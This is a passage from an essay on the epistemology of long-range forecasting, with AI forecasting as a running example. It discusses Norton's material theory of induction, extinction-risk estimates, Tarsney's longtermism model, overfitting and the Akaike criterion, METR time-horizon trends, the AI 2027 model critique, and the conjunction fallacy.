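A forecaster most needs such a fact when extending a trend beyond the data. Almost any smooth curve that fits the data will give a good enough answer between observed points, but curves that agree there can differ widely beyond them. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year for ten years. In year ten, a curve of endless doubling gives 1,024, and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of one million gives about 1,023. Few real measurements are precise enough to distinguish the two. By year thirty, the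 first curve gives about 1.07 billion and the second gives just under one million. Endless doubling has the simpler formula, but this is no evidence about whether there is a ceiling.

Norton still sees a practical use for simplicity. He advises scientists to test the simplest hypothesis first, because new data will usually expose its errors sooner. This advice holds even if nature is not simple, but it helps only when new data arrive reasonably soon.

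The obvious way to attack Norton's theory is to find good inductions that need no local facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, a defence of Norton, credits this line of criticism to Thomas Kelly and answers a version of it by Richard Dawid. If a probe on an unexplored world recorded a pulse every ten seconds for a year, surely we should expect another pulse ten seconds later, even if we knew nothing about the source. Norton could answer that we know a good deal about physical processes and how often regular ones stay regular. Even if his critics are right, they have justified expecting only the next pulse, whereas a forecast for 2100 is more like a claim about pulses many years later.

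### Which facts reach as far as 2100

On Norton's account, the value of a forecast depends on how many relevant facts will still hold at the end of the period it covers, and some clearly will.

| Background fact | How well it should hold until 2100 | What it tells a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | Almost certainly | Limits on computing speed and energy use, but not how close engineers will come |
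| Births up to now | Completely | Nearly everyone over 75 in 2100 is already alive, which limits their number |
| Firms usually buy cheaper ways of doing the same work | Fairly well, unless law or custom prevents it | The direction of change, but not its pace |
| Costs of many products fall as output grows | Well for some products over decades, but nobody knows why it should last | Likely costs for the next several years |
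| Past encounters with machines more capable than people at everything | There are none | Nothing |

We can infer little about AI from the facts that will certainly hold, and the facts that would help most are unreliable or missing. This can change as people learn more. If researchers found out what sets the pace of algorithmic progress, forecasts that depend on it would gain support. But that support would come from the finding, and calling the resulting forecast "simple" or "explanatory" would add none.

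A defender of the criteria could reply that general facts about forecasting also count as background facts. If forecasts with few adjustable assumptions usually turned out more accurate, that record would be a reason to trust the next such forecast. Norton could accept this if the record covered questions like the one at hand. They would then disagree about how widely this pattern holds, which someone would have to measure.

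### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Karl Popper thought that one kind of fact about the future would always be out of reach. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

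The second premise needs the most defence. Popper claimed that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results. To work out today what it will conclude tomorrow, a machine would have to complete tomorrow's reasoning today, so the result would no longer be in the future. A second machine might predict the first machine's results but not its own, and the two together form a larger predictor with the same problem. There is no one outside humanity to predict the results of humanity as a whole. MacIntyre's argument about radically new concepts is similar, but Popper's also covers new results stated in familiar terms.

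The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. Virmajoki's reply to MacIntyre applies here too, since the argument for the second premise concerns the content of discoveries, not their pace. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would go on doubling every year for a decade. He was nearly right, although he could not have described all the manufacturing methods that made the growth possible. Popper himself accepted conditional social predictions, such as an economist's claim about what follows from a shortage. He opposed the idea that history as a whole obeys laws of development.

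Popper's argument therefore counts heavily against anyone who claims to know how the AI systems of 2100 will work, but much less against someone who estimates how much computing they will use. Someone making that estimate still needs a reason to expect past rates to continue, as Norton demands.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts about people can change what people do, whereas predicting an eclipse doesn't affect when it happens. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a sound bank can fail because depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore's prediction became partly self-fulfilling too, since chipmakers later planned their research around keeping up with it. A forecast can also be self-defeating, like the warning that led Bell's dam owners to strengthen their dam.

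It might seem that no public forecast of this kind could be reliable. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that this does not follow. He was writing about election forecasts that sway voters, but the mathematics applies more widely. Let f(p) be the true probability of an event once people have read a forecast of p. If f changes smoothly, without jumps, there is always at least one forecast that remains correct after publication:

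$$f(p^*) = p^*$$

Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and publishing a forecast of probability p alarms the public enough to reduce that chance to f(p) = 0.4(1 − p). Publishing a forecast of 40% would lower the chance to 24%, making the forecast too pessimistic. A forecast of 29% would be roughly accurate, since the chance would then fall to about 29%.

Simon's result fails if people react abruptly. Suppose the government acts only when the published forecast is at least 20%, and that acting cuts the chance of the event from 40% to 5%. Any forecast below 20% leaves the chance at 40%, and any forecast of 20% or more lowers it to 5%, so no published number can be right. A forecaster can still say what will happen with and without government action, and these two conditional forecasts are more useful than a single number. Even when people react smoothly, finding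 the correct forecast requires knowing how they will react, and for a forecast about 2100, most of those people are not yet born.

### The probability of extinction from AI

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have all these problems. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, deduction or subjective judgment, and that none of these works here.

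An inductive estimate uses past cases. For example, an insurer predicts a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. People have proposed several reference classes for extinction by AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

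A deductive estimate uses a trusted model. Their best example is an estimate of how often asteroids large enough to threaten humanity hit the Earth. Nobody has recorded such an impact, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can calculate how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases. Data from nuclear tests help scientists estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The estimate goes far beyond the observed cases, but known physics supports each step, as Norton's theory requires. By contrast, a calculation about AI based on the brain's computing power rests on much weaker assumptions and leaves out whether people would lose control of the AI.

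Forecasters are then left to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 0.12% or less. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

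They also argue that a good track record can't show who is right. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both in nearly the same way, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. Checking the 1% forecasts directly takes fewer still. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened, so it is an exaggeration to call such errors undetectable. The harder problem is that nobody has 300 unrelated events that resemble extinction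 by AI, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over.

The rest of their argument is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and "a skilled forecaster said 3%" is not such a reason. For example, a company that benefits from freely available AI models could fairly ask why it should give them up because of someone's guess. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can help policy. They want governments to choose measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

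### Whether a government can do without a number

A common reply is that refusing to state a probability does not remove it from the decision. Suppose a safety rule costs C and would cut the risk of a disaster by a fraction f, and that the disaster would do harm worth H. If the government weighs expected costs and benefits, the rule is worth having when the probability of disaster exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{fH}$$

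If the rule costs $10 billion and halves the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, it breaks even when the chance of the disaster without the rule is 0.02%. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the rule is acting as if the chance were lower than that. If it stated its estimate, others could at least dispute it.

This reply is right about consistency, but it doesn't show that the implicit number has any support. The government might also doubt that the rule would work, or object to restrictions whatever the expected benefit. And if nobody can say whether the chance is nearer 10% or one in a million, the government can use the threshold to see what it needs to find out, but not to decide what to do.

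The reply has more force against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay objected that someone who thinks these risks are too uncertain to estimate can't confidently say which policies would raise them. The reader also asked why policies should have to make sense if the risk is negligible but need not make sense if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is reasonable for ordinary regulation, but people put at risk by someone else's project can also ask for reasons they could accept.

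A forecast can also give both explanations and probabilities, as Cotra's report did. The public-justification argument therefore seems to count more against unexplained probabilities than against probabilities in general. A government could publish a wide range, the reasons for each end and the decision each end would support.

### How the effects of an action fade

Some philosophers draw a broader conclusion from our ignorance of the future. In 1903 G. E. Moore wrote that nobody who acts rationally would rely on a forecast more than a few centuries ahead. If that is right, it undermines longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on our actions' possible effects on the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) uses a mathematical model to assess how serious this problem is.

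He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. Spending it on preventing human extinction would slightly raise the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years. He counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years. He supposes that all of humanity's work over that time could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14. He intends this to be a very pessimistic figure.

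The benefit can also be wiped out later. A war might destroy civilization in the year 9000 anyway, or if humans had died out, another intelligent species might have taken their place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the money saved civilization earlier. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events, and the main parameter of his model is r, the average number of them per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so the expected benefit fades exponentially. If humanity stays in the solar system, the expected value of the money is

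$$EV = p\,v\int_0^{T} e^{-rt}\,dt \approx \frac{pv}{r}$$

where p is the change in probability, v is the value of civilization per year, and T is the time until the earth may become uninhabitable, about 500 million years. The approximation holds when r is much larger than 1/T. Tarsney sets v at 600,000 units a year, about the amount of healthy life on earth today, so pv is 1.2 × 10^−8. The money does more good than public health only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one nullifying event every 83 million years.

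His other version assumes that people spread to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy then grows with the cube of time, so over some ranges a tenfold reduction in r multiplies the expected value by about ten thousand. The threshold for r is about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years, which is much easier to meet.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Value if people stay near the sun | Value if they settle other stars |
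|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

The money does more expected good than public health spending if its expected value is above 1 unit. Nobody knows r, but Tarsney argues that anyone would be overconfident to give less than a one-in-a-thousand chance to settling the stars, or less than a one-in-a-thousand chance to r being one in a million or lower if that happens. Multiplied together, those chances come to one in a million. The money would be worth about 47 million units if both things happened, so this possibility alone gives it an expected value of about 47 units.

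So the model does not support a general scepticism about acting for the far future. Predictable effects fade, but they may fade slowly, and uncertainty about the rate strengthens the longtermist case because the slow possibilities contribute nearly all the expected value. The argument also does not require a detailed forecast, since someone with no idea what people will be doing in the year 50,000 can still expect that there will be no people then if humanity dies out now. The result also depends on the very low p. With a p of 10^−10 and a civilization in the solar system worth a hundred times as much as today's, spending the money on the far future would have the higher expected value for any r below about 0.006.

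Tarsney is uneasy that the longtermist side's win can depend on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Many people doubt that such chances should govern a decision. Someone who follows Norton would first question the probabilities themselves, asking which facts justify one in a thousand rather than one in a billion. Tarsney answers that we know too little to rule out the favourable cases. For Norton, knowing too little to reject a claim is not evidence for it, so the two disagree about whether ignorance by itself can justify a minimum probability.

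The model also assumes that survival would be good on balance. Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, points out that this depends on weighing many uncertain considerations, including what might happen to other civilizations and arguments nobody has yet thought of. Two well-informed experts could disagree because their intuitions weigh these differently, and have no further argument to settle it. He suggests that evolution may have favoured the optimistic intuition because optimists had more children, whether or not the intuition is true. He concludes that we may have to remain agnostic, not that extinction would be better.

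In the comments, Cody Fenwick objected that nobody has shown that evolution selected for such beliefs, and that many people see no value in creating extra lives. Richard Yetter Chappell replied that if no belief that needs a judgment call is justified, then neither is belief in the external world. Fenwick seems right about evolution, but Buhler can drop that explanation and still ask why we should trust the judgments. Chappell's reply defeats a ban on all judgment calls, but it doesn't show that judgments about the next million years are reliable, because we can't check them against what happens the way we can check many everyday judgments.

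## Whether simpler forecasts are more accurate

Norton could accept simplicity as a reason to trust a forecast if simple forecasts about similar questions had usually been more accurate. A theorem in statistics gives some reason to expect this, and researchers have compared simple and complex methods on many thousands of past records. Most of those comparisons cover months or a few years. They also test different things, because people use "simple" in several ways.

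### Three meanings of simplicity

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists several meanings of simplicity, including fewer causes, fewer adjustable parameters and fewer extraneous assumptions. For forecasts, it helps to separate three meanings: having few adjustable parameters (the numbers a forecaster tunes to match past data), making few assumptions about the world, and being short to state.

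Short forecasts with few parameters often make many assumptions. "AI will go on improving at its present rate until 2060" is short and has only two parameters to estimate, a starting level and a rate. But it comes true only if money, electricity, chips and new ideas all keep arriving fast enough for more than thirty years. A forecast that includes a slowdown takes longer to state and has more parameters, but it may assume less, because it doesn't need all those supplies to last.

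Each added assumption gives a forecast another way to be wrong, but rival forecasts usually rest on different assumptions, and then counting them doesn't show which forecast is more likely. Three independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have a 73% chance of all being true, which is much better than a single assumption that is 30% likely. The length of a forecast is an even worse guide, since a short sentence can contain any number of assumptions. The best argument for simplicity concerns adjustable parameters.

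### Overfitting and the Akaike criterion

Suppose a firm's sales start at $1 million and grow by $1 million a year, but its records are wrong by $0.2 or $0.3 million each year. Over six years it records sales of 1.2, 1.7, 3.3, 3.8, 5.2 and 5.8 million. A straight line has two adjustable parameters, its height and its slope, and the best line misses every point by a little. A fifth-degree polynomial has six parameters, so it can pass through all six points exactly. For the seventh year, the line gives 6.9 million, close to the true 7 million, while the polynomial gives minus 7.7 million. The polynomial has fitted the recording errors as well as the trend, which statisticians call overfitting.

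In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how far a close fit to old data exaggerates a model's accuracy on new data. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that his result explains why simpler theories often predict better. Here a model is a whole family of curves, such as all straight lines. Let $L$ be the probability that the best-fitting curve in the family gives to the $N$ observations, and let $k$ be the number of adjustable parameters. Akaike's estimate of the model's accuracy is

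$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\ln L - k\right)$$

This estimates the fitted model's average logarithmic score per new observation from the same source. A close fit raises $\ln L$, but on average each parameter makes the total score on the old data about one unit higher than it would be on an equal amount of new data. Subtracting $k$ corrects for that.

The table shows the formula's results for the six years of sales, assuming the typical recording error is known to be $0.25 million. These results leave out the division by $N$ and a constant that all three models share.

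| Model | Parameters | $\ln L$ | $\ln L - k$ | Forecast for year seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 | −134.7 | −135.7 | 3.5 million |
| Straight line | 2 | −2.6 | −4.6 | 6.9 million |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 6 | 0 | −6.0 | −7.7 million |

The straight line gets the best score, although "no growth" is simpler. So on Akaike's criterion, a parameter is worth adding whenever it improves the fit by more than the one-unit penalty. The argument should also appeal to Norton, because it gives a particular reason for preferring fewer parameters (a model with fewer has less freedom to match errors) and the conditions under which that reason holds.

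Forster and Sober themselves noticed a problem with the criterion. Someone could take the polynomial that fits all six points, fix its six numbers, and present it as a model with nothing left to adjust. It would then score 0 and beat the straight line. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that weighing fit against simplicity works only among models that someone has a reason to consider apart from the current data. Nobody would have had a reason to propose that polynomial before seeing the sales. A similar problem arises when a forecaster tries fifty curves and publishes the one that gives the date they expected. The published curve may have only two parameters, but choosing among fifty curves gave the forecaster far more freedom than those two parameters suggest.

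The most important limitation for long-run forecasts is that Akaike's formula estimates accuracy only on new data from the same source. For the firm, it estimates how well the line would predict a second set of records for the same six years, with fresh errors. Using the line to predict sales in year seven also requires assuming that sales will keep growing in the same way, which is much harder to justify for year forty.

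Suppose that true sales in year $t$ were $t - 0.01t^2$ million. Over the first six years this curve differs from a straight line by no more than about 0.03 million, far less than the recording errors, so the straight line would usually score better than a curve with a third parameter. By year forty, however, the line would give about 37 million when true sales were 24 million, so leaving out a parameter that was not worth estimating from six years of data would ruin the forecast.

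### The record of simple and complex methods

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, found 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. In 81 of these, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that reported the size of the errors, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

By "simple" they mean that the people who use a forecast can understand how the forecaster made it, however many variables it uses. One of their best examples comes from nine statistical models of US presidential elections, which used 27 different variables between them. Andreas Graefe put all 27 into one model and gave them equal weight. Its errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical original model, and 29% smaller than those of the best one. Graefe's model included more causes than any of the originals, but he had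 not tuned the weights to past elections, so they could not overfit. Its accuracy is evidence for having few adjustable parameters and, if anything, against having few causes.

There are reasons to discount the 27% somewhat. Green and Armstrong rated the methods themselves, and they call their estimate crude. The researchers who wrote one study disagreed with how Green and Armstrong had read it. Green and Armstrong also counted rule-based forecasting as simple, though it originally had 99 rules and Armstrong had helped to develop it.

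Much of Green and Armstrong's evidence comes from the M competitions, in which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues tested many methods on the same data. The first, published in 1982, covered about a thousand series and forecasts up to 18 months ahead. The two simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller than those of the complex methods. By Green and Armstrong's count, the advantage fell to 27% in the second competition and less than 1% in the third. They think the entrants had learned to use simple methods and had dropped the worst complex ones. The complex methods may instead have been getting better.

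Simple methods did less well in the next two competitions, which came after their review. M4, in 2018, used 100,000 series. The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined a standard smoothing formula with a neural network and did nearly 10% better than the organisers' benchmark, a plain average of three smoothing methods. But all six entries that relied purely on machine learning did worse than the benchmark. In M5, held in 2020, teams forecast the sales of Walmart products 28 days ahead. The winner averaged several machine-learning models and beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20%, though only about 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark.

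Overfitting helps explain both sets of results. In M5, the teams could train one model on tens of thousands of related series, so they had plenty of data for each parameter, and the next 28 days at Walmart were much like the days before. A person forecasting AI for 2060 has only one history of AI, with a few dozen useful measurements, and no data from conditions like those of 2060. With so little data, a complex method's extra parameters are unlikely to improve its accuracy enough to make up for the overfitting they cause.

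The success of simple methods in the M competitions doesn't support extending an exponential trend for decades. The simplest of these methods forecasts no change, apart from seasonal ups and downs. Another that did well is damping, in which the forecaster lets a trend flatten out as it goes further into the future. A person who took the competitions as a guide to AI would therefore expect progress to slow down. It might be a mistake to follow them that far. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, argue that no one method of extrapolation suits every problem. They were commenting on a companion article by Armstrong, Green and Graefe that told forecasters to "be conservative". They agreed with its main ideas for the average case but objected to applying the rule automatically.

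### Simple trends in technology

Technology is one field where steady exponential change has been common. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far ahead such trends can be trusted. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, changes each year by a fixed amount $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

They applied it to 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each year in the records, they pretended not to know what came next, estimated $\mu$ from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

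The model also implies how fast the errors should grow. If the forecaster estimates $\mu$ from $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the average squared error should be roughly proportional to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from the mistake in estimating $\mu$, which the forecaster repeats every year. With $m = 5$, the sum is 1.2 at one year and 100 at twenty, so the typical error grows about ninefold. Once $\tau$ is larger than $m$, most of the error comes from the mistake in estimating $\mu$.

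The real errors grew at about this pace. The squared errors were about twice as large as the basic model implied, until Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model to allow for the tendency of good years to follow good years. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, progress was on average somewhat slower than predicted, although there are few data at that range. Forecasts based on longer histories were more accurate, up to the 16 years of history that Farmer and Lafond could test properly, which suggests that the underlying rates of progress were fairly stable.

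This is the best evidence that a very simple model can work over decades, but Farmer and Lafond selected their technologies partly with hindsight. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. They judged improvement from each technology's full record, which a forecaster partway through that period would not have had. Their results therefore show that technologies which keep improving tend to do so steadily, but are weaker evidence that a forecaster can tell in advance which technologies will keep improving.

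A more explanatory model did not do much better. Wright's law relates a product's cost to how many units manufacturers have made so far, on the theory that they learn by doing. The generalised Moore's law that Farmer and Lafond used needs only the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two and finds that in the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size. When production itself grows exponentially, as it often does, the two laws give nearly the same forecast. If production suddenly sped up or stopped, their forecasts would differ, and a forecaster would need to know which law was right about the cause of falling costs.

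### METR's time horizons

Simple extrapolation has had at least one famous success in AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly concluded that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). That was only two years ahead, and chess has an agreed rating scale, which general ability in AI lacks.

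The research organisation METR has produced the nearest thing to one. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may finish the others in minutes.

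These horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the natural forecast is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives three doubling times, which depend on how far back the data go. The table uses them to estimate how long AI would take to go from a 16-hour horizon to one of a working month (167 hours, about 3.4 doublings) or ten working years (20,000 hours, about 10.3 doublings).

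| Data from | Doubling time | 16 hours to one working month | 16 hours to ten working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 onward | 89 days | 301 days | 2.5 years |
| 2023 onward | 131 days | 443 days | 3.7 years |
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 663 days | 5.5 years |

All three rows come from the same kind of curve, with the same two parameters, and each takes one line to state. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to prefer any of them, although the slowest takes more than twice as long as the fastest. Akaike's criterion can't be used to choose between them either, because it compares models fitted to the same data, and these were fitted to different data. It could be used to compare one line through all the data with a line that bends in 2024, but the bend adds parameters, and there are few measurements to estimate them from.

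Farmer and Lafond's result would favour using the longest history, but so far this would have produced a forecast that was much too low. In early 2025 METR estimated, from data back to 2019, that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February, had a horizon of about an hour, so the trend implied about 3.6 hours by March 2026. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. A forecast based only on the most recent data would have been much closer, but this is one year of one measure, and a temporary burst of progress would have looked the same.

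In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Two months earlier, a correction to its method cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The doubling times in the table predate that correction. METR can't yet measure reliably anywhere in the range the table covers, so a forecaster who uses the table is relying on the shape of the curve.

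### The faster-than-exponential curve in AI 2027

In 2025 there was a long argument about the shape of this curve. That April the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supported it with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One version of the model started from METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 15 minutes and is a stricter measure than the 50% horizon. They assumed that the first doubling of this horizon would take 4.5 months. Each of them put about 40% probability on an exponential curve, with a constant doubling time, and about 40% on a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

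titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the second curve implies. The writer, a computational physicist who uses that pseudonym, added up the doubling times as a geometric series. If the first doubling takes $T_0$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_0\left(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}\right) = \frac{T_0\left(1 - 0.9^n\right)}{0.1}$$

This never exceeds $10\,T_0$, or 45 months, however large $n$ is. The time horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting length. The table shows the effect for the two forecasters' thresholds, counting Jurkovic's 1.5 months as 250 working hours and Lifland's ten years as 20,000. It leaves out the model's further allowance for AI speeding up AI research.

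| Starting and final time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 250 hours | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 20,000 hours | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 20,000 hours | 234 months | 45 months |

A reader tried an absurd starting point of 15 nanoseconds in the model's code and still got early dates, because starting 60 billion times lower on the superexponential curve delays the result by only about eight months. The rule "each doubling takes 10% less time" is very short and adds only one parameter to the exponential, but that parameter largely determines the result. The original model fixed it at 10%, with no uncertainty.

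Lifland and Jurkovic had reasons to expect acceleration. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may take more. METR's recent data also showed faster growth than its earlier data. titotal doubted that the argument about skills applies to AI, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects to learn from. He also noted that faster growth in the last year or so supports many curves besides this one. That seems right. The argument about skills gives some reason to expect doubling times to shrink, but not specifically by 10% each time.

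He then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, both growing faster than an exponential. Both had three parameters and fitted about equally well, so Akaike's criterion would have scored them nearly the same. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He also drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to ignore. Their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

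The full model had many more parameters than these curves. By titotal's count, one version had nine, and the version the forecasters preferred had about five more. Several were the forecasters' own guesses. For example, the preferred version started from the date when AI would match the best human score on a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland said the fit had only "informed" them. titotal also applied the model's allowance for AI speeding up research to past years. It implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Such a mismatch would have been easier to notice in a model with fewer parts.

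Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo in a comment on *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. They thanked its author, paid him $500 and agreed to fix several mistakes. They didn't accept that the mistakes undermined their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to build a better model. Lifland had already produced a revised model that allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. Its median dates were 2029 and 2030, but it still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. At first he and Kokotajlo said that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, but Lifland later edited the comment to say that it might. In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that put the full automation of coding years later than the original had.

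Other readers disagreed about how much the faults mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* describes its writer's earlier experiments with the code, which included setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. The forecasters' challenge to build something better is fair if somebody has to choose a date, but people who don't have to can take titotal's advice and look for plans that would work under several of the curves.

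METR's later measurements fit both a constant doubling time and a shrinking one. The rise from about one hour to 16 hours in 13 months is four doublings, which could come from a constant doubling time of 3.25 months, or from a first doubling of 3.8 months with each later one 10% shorter. From there, reaching tasks of one working month would take about 11 months with the constant doubling time and about seven with the shrinking one. Reaching tasks of ten working years would take about 33 months and 16 months respectively. Researchers could tell the two patterns apart within a year or so, but only if someone builds long enough tasks.

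## Whether explanation, scope and detail make a forecast more probable

Forecasters usually simplify a forecast by leaving something out, but to make it explain or cover more, they usually have to add something, such as a cause, a sequence of events or a second field in which the theory applies. Each addition is another claim that could be false. "AI will do most paid work by 2060" could come true in many ways. "AI systems will take over AI research by 2035 and will therefore do most paid work by 2060" explains more, but it comes true only if AI takes over AI research by 2035 and this leads to AI doing most paid work by 2060.

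### The conjunction rule

The conflict follows from one of the simplest laws of probability. Whenever A happens, B either happens too or does not, so

$$P(A) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ and not } B) \;\geq\; P(A \text{ and } B)$$

because no probability is below zero. "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, even if B would be an excellent explanation of A. Van Fraassen relied on the same law when he denied that extra information gives an extra reason for belief.

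A forecaster finds the probability of a chain of events by multiplying the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. The steps therefore need not be independent. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, the same as six independent premises at 90%, and six at 80% give 26%. For a six-step story to be as likely as not, the steps must average about 89%.

Professional forecasters can wrongly give a detailed forecast a higher probability than one part of it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries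 would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Similarly, the average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that their answer to the easier question raises their estimate for the harder one. Another of their experiments supports this. They told students that a health survey had picked a man at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option cannot be more probable, but 58% chose it. When they asked about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, the share fell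 to 29%. The connection between age and heart attacks seems to have caused about half of the errors.

Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler. On average, one group ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely than another group ranked "killed one of his employees", even though the second description also covers killings for other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman found that, in problems of this type, a motive tended to make an act seem more likely if it explained the act well, was fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people immediately. A forecaster's ingenious mechanism for the rise of AI will often meet all three conditions.

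The analysts in Istanbul have a fair defence. Nobody saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Anyone who had not thought of an invasion of Poland learned of a new route to a diplomatic crisis from the question, and was right to raise their estimate. On this reading, the group that saw only the suspension made the mistake, by failing to imagine such a route. Detailed stories can therefore be useful for revealing routes that people have overlooked. But anyone who learns of such a route should then judge the outcome at least as probable as the story. The defence also does not cover the heart-attack question, because each student compared the two statements directly.

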